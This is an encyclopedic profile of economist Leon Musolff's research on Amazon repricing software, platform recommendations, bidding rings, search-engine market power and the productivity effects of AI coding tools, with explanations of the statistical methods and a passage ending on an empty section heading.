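# Leon Musolff: career and research on digital markets and AI

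## Career, collaborators and methods

Leon Musolff is an economist at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. He first studied online marketplaces, focusing on the software merchants use to set prices and the recommendations platforms use to steer shoppers. More recently, he has measured how artificial intelligence affects programmers' output.

Musolff's work on programmers has brought him a wide audience. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated that developers who adopted a full set of AI coding tools made 180% more code changes but only 30% more finished releases. Quartz (2026) reported the gap to business readers, and the three economists discussed the work at seminars at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and the Government Office of the Czech Republic. The work has drawn interest partly because programmers adopted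 AI early and their work passes through well-defined stages that leave records. This makes programming one of the first trades in which people can check whether faster work on single tasks leads to more finished products.

Musolff's move from pricing software to coding assistants was a fairly small change of subject, because in both cases he studies how automating a narrow task affects the wider market or the finished product. The wider effect can differ a good deal from the immediate one. In an abstract for the University of Pennsylvania's *Theory Seminar*, for instance, he reported that prices fall on average when merchants switch on automatic pricing, but that some of the available strategies raise both the merchant's prices and its competitors' prices.

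### From Princeton to Wharton

Musolff did his doctoral work in economics at Princeton. The university's *2021 Job Market Candidates* lists his fields as industrial organization and the economics of digitization. Jakub Kastl was his adviser, and his references were Kastl, Kate Ho and Adam Kapor.

Economists seeking a first academic post circulate a single "job market paper" as the main evidence of their ability. Musolff's was "Entry into Two-Sided Markets Shaped by Platform-Guided Search". In a two-sided market, an intermediary connects two groups that need each other, here the buyers and sellers on Amazon Marketplace. Amazon runs that marketplace and also sells goods on it. Because its algorithms decide which offers shoppers see first, Amazon could favor its own products, a practice that regulators call self-preferencing.

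According to its abstract (Toulouse School of Economics, 2022), *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search* departs from earlier research mainly by allowing the number of sellers to change. If a platform always shows the cheapest offer first, merchants have to cut prices, and shoppers gain at once. But thinner margins also give new merchants less reason to join, so shoppers may later have fewer offers to choose from, an effect that a model with a fixed set of sellers would miss.

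He presented the paper in an online seminar at Toulouse on April 19, 2022, when his hosts still listed his affiliation as Princeton. On July 19 he gave a webinar on it for the Luohan Academy, a research institute founded by the e-commerce company Alibaba. The topic had become political by then, and the academy's announcement, *Entry into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search* (2022), opened with the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a US House bill aimed at the conflicts of interest that arise when a dominant platform also controls other businesses.

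Microsoft Research lists Musolff among the postdoctoral researchers who joined in 2022. He worked in the Economics and Computation group at its New England laboratory. Postdocs there stay for one or two years and have no corporate duties. They can get access to kinds of company data that university economists rarely see, such as records of advertising auctions, web browsing and employee behavior.

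Musolff went from Microsoft to Wharton, where he is now an assistant professor of Business Economics and Public Policy. *AI Is Producing More Software. Why Isn't It Being Used?*, a Knowledge at Wharton article about his coding research published on September 8, 2026, identifies him as a member of the faculty. He is also affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organization that circulates economists' working papers. He has taught an advanced microeconomics course for managers, with units on competition among a few large firms and on charging different customers different prices.

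Leon Musolff's faculty profile at Wharton lists research interests that go somewhat beyond the studies he is known for. They include how a platform can design its marketplace to detect bidding rings, which are groups of bidders who secretly agree not to compete with one another. His newer topics include the markets for cloud computing and search engines.

### Co-authors and the Microsoft connection

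Mert Demirer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked with Musolff on both of his studies of coding tools. Demirer is also an industrial organization economist and held the same kind of postdoc at Microsoft Research, starting in 2020. Their earlier joint study, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), analyzes three experiments with an AI coding assistant. Their coauthors were Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Tobias Salz of MIT, and Sonia Jaffe and Sida Peng, both of Microsoft. The staff list in Microsoft Research's *Economics and Computation* includes Jaffe as a senior principal researcher, so half of the six authors work or have worked at Microsoft Research.

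Liyuan Yang is the third author of the 2026 study. Yang was at MIT and has since become a doctoral student in economics at Boston University, according to Eastwood's article for MIT's Sloan School of Management, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and Matthew Gentzkow worked with Musolff on a randomized experiment about search engines.

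Microsoft has a stake in the results of this research. It owns GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code, and GitHub sells Copilot, one of the tools studied. Microsoft was also one of the three companies that ran the experiments, and two of its employees were among the authors. The 2026 study has no Microsoft author, but it relies on the company's internal telemetry, which is data that software automatically sends back about how it is used. Demirer and colleagues combined this telemetry with public data from GitHub to work out when each developer first used each tool. The Mack Institute for Innovation Management at Wharton and the Chicago AI Incubator supplied part of the funding, and the NBER notes that at least one author has disclosed further relationships that might be relevant.

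Some dependence on company data is hard to avoid, since public records alone do not show who subscribes to an autocomplete tool. As a result, outsiders cannot rerun the whole analysis without the company's permission. A seller of coding tools is unlikely to have wanted the finding that most of the extra code never turns into extra releases, which weakens the suspicion that the result was meant to flatter the company. The company could still have had a subtler influence, for example over which questions the available data allow researchers to ask.

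### Speaking about AI

Musolff presented the coding study at Wharton's third annual AI and the Future of Work Conference, held on May 20 and 21, 2026. The organizers' account, Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Science Fiction to Standard Operating Procedure* (2026), includes remarks of his that go a little beyond the paper. He said the bottleneck is human review, because an AI tool may write code in minutes, but someone still has to check it before it goes into the product, and reviewers have no more time than before. He told the audience that he lacks the time to read "all of this stuff that's being generated."

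He also asked whether AI is repeating the economist Robert Solow's puzzle that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. His answer was a qualified no. Overall coding activity on GitHub has sped up since 2025, so the gains do show in the totals, but new software releases have risen less, and by amounts that vary between marketplaces. He acknowledged the limits of public, observational data and said his measures do not yet capture how complex the new code is or how hard it will be to maintain. None of these remarks concerns AI safety or catastrophic risk.

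The organizers put the increase in releases at about 40%, but the estimate in the working paper from the same month is 30%, and the paper is the better source. Demirer gave Eastwood the advice to managers that appears in press coverage of the study, such as making teams smaller and moving staff toward the late stages of a project. Musolff may or may not agree with it.

### How the studies work

Musolff works in industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete and how their markets are structured. A typical question in his work is whether merchants compete more or less intensely when they let software set their prices. Such questions are hard to answer because nobody can observe the same merchant in the same week both with and without the software. Much of the skill is in finding a believable substitute for the missing observation.

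A randomized experiment creates a comparison group by assigning a treatment by chance, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. In the trials that Cui and colleagues analyzed, for example, Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company each gave a random subset of their developers access to an AI coding assistant. Programmers who seek out a new tool may be keener than their colleagues or may have just begun a busy project, so researchers who simply compared users with non-users could mistake the effects of these differences for an effect of the tool. Random assignment puts keen and less keen programmers in both groups in roughly equal proportions.

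Often no lottery is available, and an event study is the usual fallback. It compares outcomes before and after an event, usually against similar units that did not experience it. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the event is a merchant's first use of a repricer, software that changes the merchant's prices automatically in response to competitors' prices. In its simplest form the calculation is a difference between two differences:

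effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here A is the average outcome for those who adopt the software, C is the average for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the event. Suppose that merchants who switch on a repricer cut the price of a kettle from $40 to $36, while similar merchants without one cut it from $40 to $39. The estimated effect is (−4) − (−1) = −3, a price cut of $3. The other $1 looks like a general fall in kettle prices.

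This comparison is valid only if the adopters' prices would also have fallen by a dollar without the repricer. That may not be true if, for example, a merchant buys the software in the same week he decides to clear out old stock, since the price would then have dropped anyway. Researchers check whether the two groups' prices moved together before the event. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but this doesn't prove that they would have kept moving together afterward.

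Regulators often want to know the effects of rules that have not been tried, such as a ban on self-preferencing. Experiments and event studies measure the effects of past events, so economists predict those effects with a structural model, an explicit model of how people or firms decide that is fitted to data. Musolff's job market paper on Amazon, for example, uses a model in which sellers decide whether to enter the marketplace.

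To build such a model, the economist first writes down the choices each party faces. Shoppers pick among the offers they notice, and sellers set prices and stay out if they expect to lose money. The economist then estimates values, such as how strongly shoppers react to a price or how much it costs a seller to enter, that make the model's sales resemble the recorded ones. Finally, the economist changes a rule, such as the one that picks the recommended offer, and works out what the same shoppers and sellers would do. If real sellers enter for reasons the model omits, this prediction may be wrong even when the model closely fits past sales.

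Whatever a study's design, its estimate comes from a limited number of people and would have been somewhat different with others. The standard error (SE) measures this uncertainty, and about two SEs on either side of an estimate give a 95% interval. Cui and colleagues found that the coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26.08%, with an SE of 10.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 5% to about 47%. Because this interval excludes zero, it is decent evidence that the tool helped, but how much it helped is much less clear.

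That interval is wide even though the three experiments together covered 4,867 developers. The standard error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many people. This is one reason to use observational data on more than 100,000 developers. But the standard error reflects only chance variation in the sample. If the developers who adopt AI tools were about to become more productive anyway, a very large sample would give a precise but wrong estimate. Demirer and colleagues therefore compared their observational estimate for autocomplete, a tool that suggests code while the developer types, with the experimental result of Cui and colleagues for the same tool in the same period.

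## Observing pricing algorithms on an online marketplace

Musolff is the sole author of *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of Amazon Marketplace published in *Management Science*. Amazon lists all merchants who sell the same product, such as a particular shoe in a particular size, on a single page. Its algorithm picks at most one of their offers for the Buy Box, the panel with the "Add to Cart" button. Industry experts estimate that about 80% of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box.

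Since the shoes are identical, the choice depends largely on price. If a competitor cuts its price by 1%, a merchant can lose more than half of its demand through the Buy Box. In the textbook model of this kind of competition, named after Joseph Bertrand, sellers undercut one another until the price equals their cost and nobody makes a profit.

A merchant with hundreds of products can't watch every page for rivals' one-cent price cuts, so many pay a repricing company to adjust their prices. Amazon notifies the company within seconds when an offer on a page changes, and the company's software applies the merchant's rule and sends back a new price. Musolff obtained the records of one such company, which received more than a billion notifications between August 2018 and March 2020. Each notification lists the twenty lowest-priced offers on the page, so he could see the same information the software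 used.

The main repricers follow simple rules, as shown by the settings screens that Musolff reproduces in the online appendix to *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. A merchant chooses which competitors to count, how far to undercut them, a minimum price, and what to do when a competitor goes below that minimum. All the repricers Musolff examined can undercut competitors, and most can also jump back up to a maximum price. One company, Informed, offers a "Smart Price Reset" that makes this jump in the hours with the fewest past sales "in order to help drive prices up." In a thesis that includes an experiment with commercial repricers, Bramante also found that they were less sophisticated than expected, but that even simple ones could behave collusively in some markets.

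### Prices fall, then some rise

Musolff's first result is that merchants cut their own prices by 16.93% after switching on a repricer, and market prices fell by 9.67%. His event study followed 27,314 offers, comparing each with its own past and allowing for price changes common to all offers on the same date.

The merchants' prices fell by about 7% on the first day, while the Buy Box price did not change. After 60 days, their prices were about 15% lower and the Buy Box price was about 9% lower. Their share of the Buy Box also rose by about nine percentage points, from 26%.

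The first-day drop is the most convincing part, since prices had been steady and fell just as the software took over. The market-wide fall is less convincing because it builds up over two months. Competitors may be responding to the new undercutter, but a merchant may also buy a repricer because it expects a price war. Musolff has few observations from before the switch, so he can check for earlier trends over only about 20 days. His standard errors also treat each offer as independent, although one merchant may switch on the software for many offers at once, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than he reports.

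It is also unclear whether the merchants gained. Musolff could see sales and costs for 4,035 offers, and sales and profits on those offers declined after activation. He warns that these merchants are unusual, because those who report their costs to a repricing company are probably more sophisticated than most.

His second event study tracks prices from when a merchant turns on a resetting strategy. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. The resetting merchant's highest daily price jumped by about 13% immediately, but the Buy Box price was only about 3% higher after a month and 8% higher after three months, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 13%.

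That slow climb doesn't quite fit the explanation, since a repricer can respond to a competitor within minutes. Merchants may have been gradually raising their minimum and maximum prices. Or they may turn on resets when they expect a market to recover, which would make the resets look more effective than they are. When Musolff adds crowded markets to the sample, the effect on competitors becomes weaker and more ambiguous. He attributes this to the many merchants there who do not use repricers and so do not follow.

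Failures in the repricing company's system gave him a cleaner test. Some scheduled resets never happened because the system had too many price changes to process, usually due to activity on unrelated products. Competitors' prices were 1.23% higher and the Buy Box price was 1.94% higher on days when a reset went through than on days when it failed. These are effects of single resets, so they can't confirm a long-run rise of 11.4%, but they are good evidence that resets push prices up.

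### Why a reset pays

In a hypothetical example of the mechanism, two merchants sell the same board game, which costs each of them $10. One copy sells every hour, to a buyer who takes the cheaper offer and will pay up to $20. The merchants take turns changing their prices in whole dollars.

Suppose first that both sellers undercut each other but never price below $11. The price soon reaches $11 and stays there. If they share the sales equally, each earns $3 over six hours.

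Now suppose that one of them, the resetter, raises its price to $20 whenever its next cut would take it down to $14. The other still undercuts, and it starts at $15.

| Hour | Price change | Sale and profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resetter jumps to $20 | Undercutter sells at $15, earns $5 |
| 2 | Undercutter moves to $19 | Undercutter sells at $19, earns $9 |
| 3 | Resetter moves to $18 | Resetter sells at $18, earns $8 |
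| 4 | Undercutter moves to $17 | Undercutter sells at $17, earns $7 |
| 5 | Resetter moves to $16 | Resetter sells at $16, earns $6 |
| 6 | Undercutter moves to $15 | Undercutter sells at $15, earns $5 |

The resetter earns $14 instead of $3, even though it gives up the first two sales. The undercutter earns even more, $26, and buyers pay an average of $16.67 instead of $11. The undercutter's software follows the price up to $19 because its rule is to charge a dollar less than the competitor, which now charges $20. A merchant that resets at night loses fewer sales while its price is high. In his seminar abstract for the University of Pennsylvania, Musolff describes such resets as a way to "bait" competitors.

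### Edgeworth cycles and delegated pricing

Slow declines followed by sudden jumps look like Edgeworth cycles, named after Francis Edgeworth. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole gave the standard account in 1988. In their model, two firms with identical products take turns setting prices, and each picks its best response every time. They undercut each other until further cuts are not worthwhile, and then one drops its price straight to cost. Both then want the price to rise, but each prefers the other to go first, so they wait and raise the price only at random moments.

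Amazon's price cycles differ from those in the Maskin-Tirole model because of how the pricing software works. Its settings screens give merchants no way to randomize or to drop suddenly to cost. Musolff therefore uses a model of "delegated strategies", in which a merchant chooses a rule and its limits once and the software then applies them. The same merchant always resets the price, so neither waits at the bottom of the cycle, and the price need not fall to cost. In one of his numerical examples, the two merchants together earn 88% of what a monopolist would, compared with 50% in the Maskin-Tirole version.

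The resetter chooses the top of the cycle, u, and the bottom, ℓ, to make its average profit as large as possible:

V = [1 / (u − ℓ + Δ)] × ∫ ½π(p) dp, taken from ℓ to u

π(p) is the profit a monopolist would make at price p, and it is halved because the two merchants share the sales. Δ is the time the resetter loses with each reset. A longer cycle means fewer resets but includes prices further from the monopoly price. The best cycle has the same profit at its top and bottom prices, π(u) = π(ℓ). If profit falls off equally on both sides of the monopoly price, that price lies halfway between ℓ and u. The average price over the decline is then the monopoly price, and for half of the decline buyers pay more than a monopolist would charge.

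This holds only when an undercutter meets a resetter. Two undercutters drive the price down to cost. Two resetters do the same in the model, because each gains by pricing just below the other's range. Let γ be the share of merchants who undercut, c their cost and pₘ the monopoly price. If merchants meet in random pairs, the long-run average price is

p = [1 − 2γ(1 − γ)]c + 2γ(1 − γ)pₘ

The term 2γ(1 − γ) is the chance that a pair is mixed, and it is never more than one half. The average price across the market is therefore at least midway between cost and the monopoly price, and even the midpoint is a large increase if merchants used to price near cost.

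During the transition, prices can dip below their starting level while undercutters spread, then rise as merchants turn to resets to escape the price wars. A fall in prices when repricers arrive is therefore weak evidence about where prices will end up.

Musolff conditions this prediction on the available software staying the same, and he models merchants as shortsighted and competing in pairs. In an extension with more sellers, two or more undercutters on one page keep reacting to each other and the cycle fails. The model also omits price matching, a rule that many repricers offer. Two sellers using it could settle at the monopoly price, and a search for cycles would miss them.

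Cycling was still rare in his data. His detection program found exactly one cycling offer on a product page 1.49% of the time, but the program is strict and misses many real cycles. The sample includes only products with at least one merchant using a repricer, so cycles are probably rarer on Amazon as a whole. The records end in March 2020, so they can't show whether prices later rose as the model predicts.

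### Is it collusion?

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Competition law applies mostly to agreements, so tacit collusion can harm buyers without being illegal.

The term fits the resetter, which raises its price to get others to follow, fairly well, but it fits the undercutter less well. In the usual theory of collusion, each firm keeps its price high because it expects the others to punish a cut. The undercutter faces no such threat and cuts its price at every turn, as a competitor would. "Price leadership" would arguably be a better name for what Musolff found.

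A shared software supplier makes the legal question harder. A commentary in The Sling argues that repricers with common strategies can produce collusive prices even if sellers never coordinate directly. Harrington (2024) proposes a test for cases in which several firms adopt a pricing algorithm from the same outside company. The adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters if the firms coordinated their decisions to adopt the algorithm, but not if they decided independently.

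Other recent research suggests that the effect depends on what else the software controls. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies algorithms that set both prices and advertising bids. These algorithms can learn to bid less against one another, which lowers sellers' costs and can lower prices. In the paper's data on actual prices, heavier use of algorithms is associated with lower prices where shoppers find it hard to search. The merchants in Musolff's study delegate only pricing to software, so his study leaves out this possible benefit.

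UCLA Anderson Review's *How Amazon Can Shape Prices by Responding to Rivals* describes a working paper by Eunsun Kim, a doctoral candidate who recorded prices at major online retailers every couple of hours. Kim suggests that a dominant retailer can help push prices up by how it responds to competitors, and can keep most of the gains. Such a retailer is in a similar position to the undercutter in the invented example, where following was more profitable than leading.

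### Recommendations and entry

Musolff and Kwok Hao Lee of the National University of Singapore also study the Buy Box in *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search*. In the September 2023 version, they combine sales and recommendation data on 50,486 products with a structural model of shoppers, prices and entry. They estimate that 34% of shoppers consider only the recommended offer. Cutting an offer's price by 1% raises its chance of being recommended by roughly 20%.

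They then use the model to compare Amazon with and without the recommendations. When merchants can adjust their prices, recommendations lower the cheapest price by an average of 28% of the manufacturer's suggested price. When merchants can also decide whether to enter the market, about 4.4 fewer do so for each product. Those who stay away mostly have high costs, so shoppers lose less than one might expect from that number.

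Amazon's own offers get an advantage in the algorithm worth as much as a 6% price cut. Lee and Musolff nevertheless find that this favoritism slightly benefits shoppers, by about $9 per product per month, because shoppers prefer to buy from Amazon anyway, and that it has almost no effect on entry. But the calculation holds Amazon's prices fixed. A rise of more than 2% could turn the benefit into a loss, and Amazon might well charge more if its position were secure. Eisfeld, Yan and Yu (2026) show that other merchants' prices change by 5% to 6% in the days after Amazon's own offer appears or disappears.

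Britain has since regulated Amazon's algorithm, providing a real-world test. According to *Does Regulating Platform Recommendation Algorithms Help Sellers and Buyers?*, a Marketing Science Institute summary, the rules increased price competition, mainly in niche markets with lower-rated products, but variety and purchases fell. The result supports Lee and Musolff's doubt that ending self-preferencing would help shoppers much, though they expected little effect on the number of sellers.

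### Detecting bidding rings

Musolff's work on bidding rings is about ordinary collusion, in which firms make a secret agreement. The setting is ProZorro, the electronic system that all public bodies in Ukraine have had to use for purchasing since August 2016. Firms first submit bids at the same time. The system then reveals the bids and lets the firms lower them in turn, with the lowest bidder going last.

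In *Detection of Collusive Networks in Multistage Auctions*, Baránek, Musolff and Titl (2025) look for firms that pass up an obvious chance to win. Firms usually open with bids above their costs, so two close opening bids suggest that the firms have similar costs and could both bid lower. Suppose two firms open at $100,000 and $101,000, and each could do the work for $90,000. The second firm should then bid below $100,000. If it regularly undercuts other firms in this position but never this one, the two may belong to the same bidding ring.

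This reasoning has a gap because the first firm moves last and can respond to the cut. A rival that expects to lose anyway has no reason to undercut. In a supplemental appendix from October 2026, the three economists close the gap by assuming a small chance that the first firm's final bid fails to arrive. Undercutting is then worth trying whenever winning at the lower price would be profitable.

To check the method, they compared its results with the penalties imposed by Ukraine's competition authority. Flagged pairs were 8.98 times as likely as others to be sanctioned (standard error 2.65, 95% interval about 4 to 14). The method identified 1,857 collusive firms in all, many of which the authority had not punished. These firms took part in 15.57% of auctions and raised costs by an estimated 1.95%. Those totals are less certain than the match with known cases, since a firm may also fail to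 undercut because it has little spare capacity or isn't paying attention. But such a firm should be slow to undercut any rival, and the method is designed to flag firms that hold back only against particular ones.

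## Randomized experiments on search engines and a coding assistant

Many Amazon shoppers buy whichever offer the Buy Box shows them, and many people may similarly use Google because it is their default search engine. Google is the default in Chrome, its own browser, and pays about $26 billion a year to be the default in other browsers and on Android devices. It handles about 90% of the world's web searches, and in 2024 a US court ruled that it is a monopolist and has acted anticompetitively. Google argues that people use it because it is better.

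Researchers can't tell from search records whether someone uses Google because they prefer it or because they have never considered an alternative. Musolff therefore ran a randomized experiment with Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo, Matthew Gentzkow and Tobias Salz. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results.

### Why people stay with Google

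In March and April 2024, the economists recruited US desktop users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample included the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them used Google at the start, and nearly all the rest of the experiment tests whether they would switch to Microsoft's Bing.

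The researchers asked 149 Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and walked them through the settings. This active choice makes switching easier and prompts people to think about a question they may never have considered. It raised Bing's share by only 1.2 percentage points. An earlier version by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), under the same title, put the gain at 1.1 points. Either figure is about two people. Still, if 10% of Google users would pick Bing when asked, a group of 149 would almost certainly have included more than two of them.

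The researchers offered other Google users $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to make an active choice too, with no further payment. Of those offered $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those who switched chose to stay with Bing, the same figure as in the 2025 version.

Those who switched are not typical, since people with a strong preference for Google would have turned down the money. Counting everyone who received an offer, including those who refused, gives a fairer comparison. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22% of this group's searches, compared with 2.5% in the group that had only made an active choice. Both groups had chosen their search engine freely, so the difference comes from having tried Bing.

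Google users seem to have expected Bing to be worse than it is. For some participants, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, so that the least relevant links on each page came first. They still rated Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before trying it. In an exit survey, 66% of those who chose to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected. But 57% said they had gotten used to it, so habit may explain part of the effect.

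To measure inattention, the economists paid another group $10 to use Bing for only two days and then did not ask them to choose again. Bing's share of their searches fell from 73% to about 40% after four weeks and then leveled off. The share was 22% among people whom the economists had asked to choose again. Of those still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing.

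The economists then fitted a structural model to these results. In simplified form, Bing's share among people whose browser starts with Google is

s = (1 − φ) × S(b − k)

Here φ is the share of people who never think about their search engine, b is how good people believe Bing is compared with Google, k is the cost of switching, and S(x) is the fraction of people whose personal taste for Google is weaker than x. The estimated φ is 34%, and the estimated k is less than a cent per two weeks. The median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, or $2.99 after trying it. That 21-cent difference matters because many people are close to indifferent between the two search engines, and an offer of $1 gave Bing a 31% share.

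In the model, Bing's share of US desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24% (26% in the 2025 version) if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good Bing was. Google would keep about three-quarters of searches, so most of its lead reflects a real preference. Correcting beliefs alone would add about 9 points to Bing's share. Attention and effortless switching without corrected beliefs would not raise it, because slightly more people would leave Bing for Google than the reverse. The combined effect is larger because people who would like Bing still have to think of switching.

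### Remedies for Google's dominance

In the model, a choice screen in Chrome would therefore have an effect of only 1.3 points. Making Bing the default everywhere would cut Google's share by 39 points, but it would leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each. Much of that loss would fall on people who strongly prefer Google but never get around to switching back.

In a ProMarket article, the economists propose that regulators ban monopolists from buying default positions, then require a choice screen once people have had time to try an alternative. In the 2026 model, two weeks with Bing as the default followed by a choice screen lowers Google's share by 15 percentage points and leaves users about as well off as before.

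They expect a much smaller effect from making Google share its search data. Using Bing's records, they estimate that access to Google's data would raise the click-through rate on Bing's top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. In September 2025 the US court nevertheless ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. It also banned exclusive distribution contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement.

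The estimate for data sharing is the study's least certain result. It comes from search terms that were new to Bing, and the experiment shows only roughly how much people care about better results. Reversing the results lowered Bing's share by 3.4 points, with a standard error of 2.9. Smaller competitors may benefit more than Bing, because each doubling of the data is estimated to improve results by about the same amount, and a much smaller company would get more doublings from Google's data.

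The experiment covered only desktop computers, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to change search engines for $10. Musolff, Allcott and Castillo have all worked at Microsoft Research, and Bing supplied data. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation. According to the disclosure in ProMarket, Microsoft had no right to review the paper.

As a further safeguard, the economists said in advance how they would analyze the results. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2024) planned in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* to offer most participants $20, but they changed the payments before filing a final plan in February 2024, a month before recruitment began.

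### Three trials of GitHub Copilot

The companies designed and ran the trials of GitHub Copilot, so Musolff and his coauthors did not have the same control over them. The trials used the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, an autocomplete tool that offered suggestions for developers to accept or ignore. Agents that can write and edit code with much less help have since overtaken it, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of current tools.

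All three companies tracked their code on GitHub, so the researchers could count developers' contributions. Developers record each set of related changes as a commit. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. Cui and colleagues treat a pull request as a completed task.

The amount of work in a pull request varies by company. Before the trials, developers in the control groups averaged 0.86 pull requests a week at Microsoft and 0.13 at Accenture, a consulting firm whose developers often change clients' live systems and must pass more checks. The researchers therefore measured percentage changes within each company.

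Microsoft emailed a random half of its participants to say they could sign up for Copilot. Accenture's trial took place in Southeast Asia and added a training session and encouragement from managers. The third company, an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer, gave its teams access in random order over six weeks. The table's sample sizes come from the online appendix to Cui and colleagues' *Management Science* article, and the separate effects come from their June 2025 manuscript.

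| Company | Trial | Developers | Share given access | Effect of use on pull requests (SE) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept. 2022–Apr. 2023 | 1,521 | About 50% | +27.4% (12.9) | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | July–Dec. 2023 | 316 | About 61% | +17.9% (18.7) | −19% to 55% |
| Unnamed company | Sept.–Oct. 2023 | 3,030 | All, in random order | +54.0% (42.6) | −30% to 138% |
| Combined | | 4,867 | | +26.1% (10.3) | 6% to 46% |

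Only Microsoft's result is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. The combined figure of 26% mainly reflects that result, because it is an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates. The standard errors imply weights of about 64% for Microsoft, 30% for Accenture and 6% for the third company, although the third company supplied most of the developers.

It is also much smaller than an earlier laboratory result. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked recruited developers to write a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. If that means they needed 55.8% less time, they could have completed more than twice as many such tasks per hour. Cui and colleagues point out that some real tasks suit Copilot less well and developers spend only part of their time writing code.

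### From access to use

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers with access to Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. The company sent two reminders in February 2023, which brought the figure to 42.5%. Since developers decided for themselves whether to sign up, the researchers couldn't simply compare users with nonusers.

Instead, they used random access as an instrument, meaning something that changes whether people use the tool but has no other effect on their output. In its simplest form the calculation is

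effect of use = difference in output between the groups ÷ difference in the share using the tool

During the first 29 weeks of the Microsoft experiment, developers with access to Copilot completed 3.91% more pull requests than those without. The published estimates imply that the share of developers using Copilot averaged about 18 percentage points higher in the group with access over that period. If the extra output came only from these additional users, Copilot raised their output by about 22% (3.91% ÷ 0.18).

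The assumption that being given access affected developers' output only through their use of Copilot is more plausible at Microsoft, which sent only emails, than at Accenture, where managers' encouragement might have made people work harder whether or not they used the tool. The result also applies only to developers who started using Copilot because they were in the group with access, and others might gain more or less.

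Dividing by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. The 22% estimate for Microsoft has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so it is consistent with no effect. To get a more precise estimate, Cui and colleagues included later weeks and gave more weight to weeks when the two groups' use of Copilot differed more. A week in which both groups use Copilot equally gives almost no information about its effect.

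But the main result depends on the weights. Without them, the combined estimate is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An early preview of the project, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covered 1,974 developers at Microsoft and Accenture and already warned that the estimates were statistically significant only with such weights.

### How far to trust the result

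This would be less of a concern if the researchers had committed to the weights in advance. But Cui and colleagues registered the trials on October 7, 2024, after they had ended, so the registration can't show that they chose the weights before seeing the data. A draft was already public by that date, since the blogger jsr6720 cites one dated September 5 in *msft accenture and f100 swe walk into a bar*.

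The economists answer that the companies ran the trials to make business decisions and only later shared the data. Demirer told Walsh the same thing in an interview, *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*. That explains the missing plan well, but it doesn't remove the problem.

Microsoft's involvement also raises a conflict-of-interest concern, because it sells Copilot, employs two of the authors, and collaborated with the other two companies on their trials. However, the authors published an unfavorable result that they could easily have left out. Accenture had begun an earlier trial in April 2023 and abandoned it after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, Copilot reduced pull requests by an estimated 39%. This is very weak evidence of harm, because the SE was 37 points and the records of who used the tool were incomplete. Including the trial lowers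 the combined estimate to 21.3% (SE 9.9).

Counts of pull requests also don't measure the quality of the code. Demirer told Walsh that the researchers had no access to the code itself. For Microsoft, they looked at code reviews and found that the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, with no significant change in the number of comments or in conflicts with other people's changes. This is mildly reassuring, although a busy reviewer may approve code without reading it closely.

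The evidence from Accenture is less reassuring. Developers there ran 92% more builds (attempts to turn code into a working program), but the share that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and then running the code to see whether it worked. Across the companies with data, commits rose by 13.6% (SE 10.0), an increase that could easily be due to chance.

### Who gained most

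Cui and colleagues say in the published abstract that less experienced developers adopted Copilot more often and gained more from it. The evidence comes from Microsoft, the only company that shared data on experience, and is stronger for adoption than for gains. By the end of the data period, 81.6% of developers with below-median time at the company had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of the rest, a gap of about 9 points with a standard error of 2.2.

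Using Copilot raised pull requests by an estimated 39% among newer developers and 13% among those with longer tenure. If the true effect were the same in both groups, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in five (p = 0.21). The estimates were 40% for developers in junior positions and 7% for those in senior positions, a difference that is also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

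There is clearer evidence that access to the tool had a larger effect on newer developers. Access raised their pull requests by 15%, while the estimate for longer-serving developers was a 5% fall. But newer developers were also more likely to take up Copilot, and longer-serving developers more often gave it up after a trial, so newer developers may not have gained more from each hour of use.

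## Observing 100,000 developers who adopted AI coding tools

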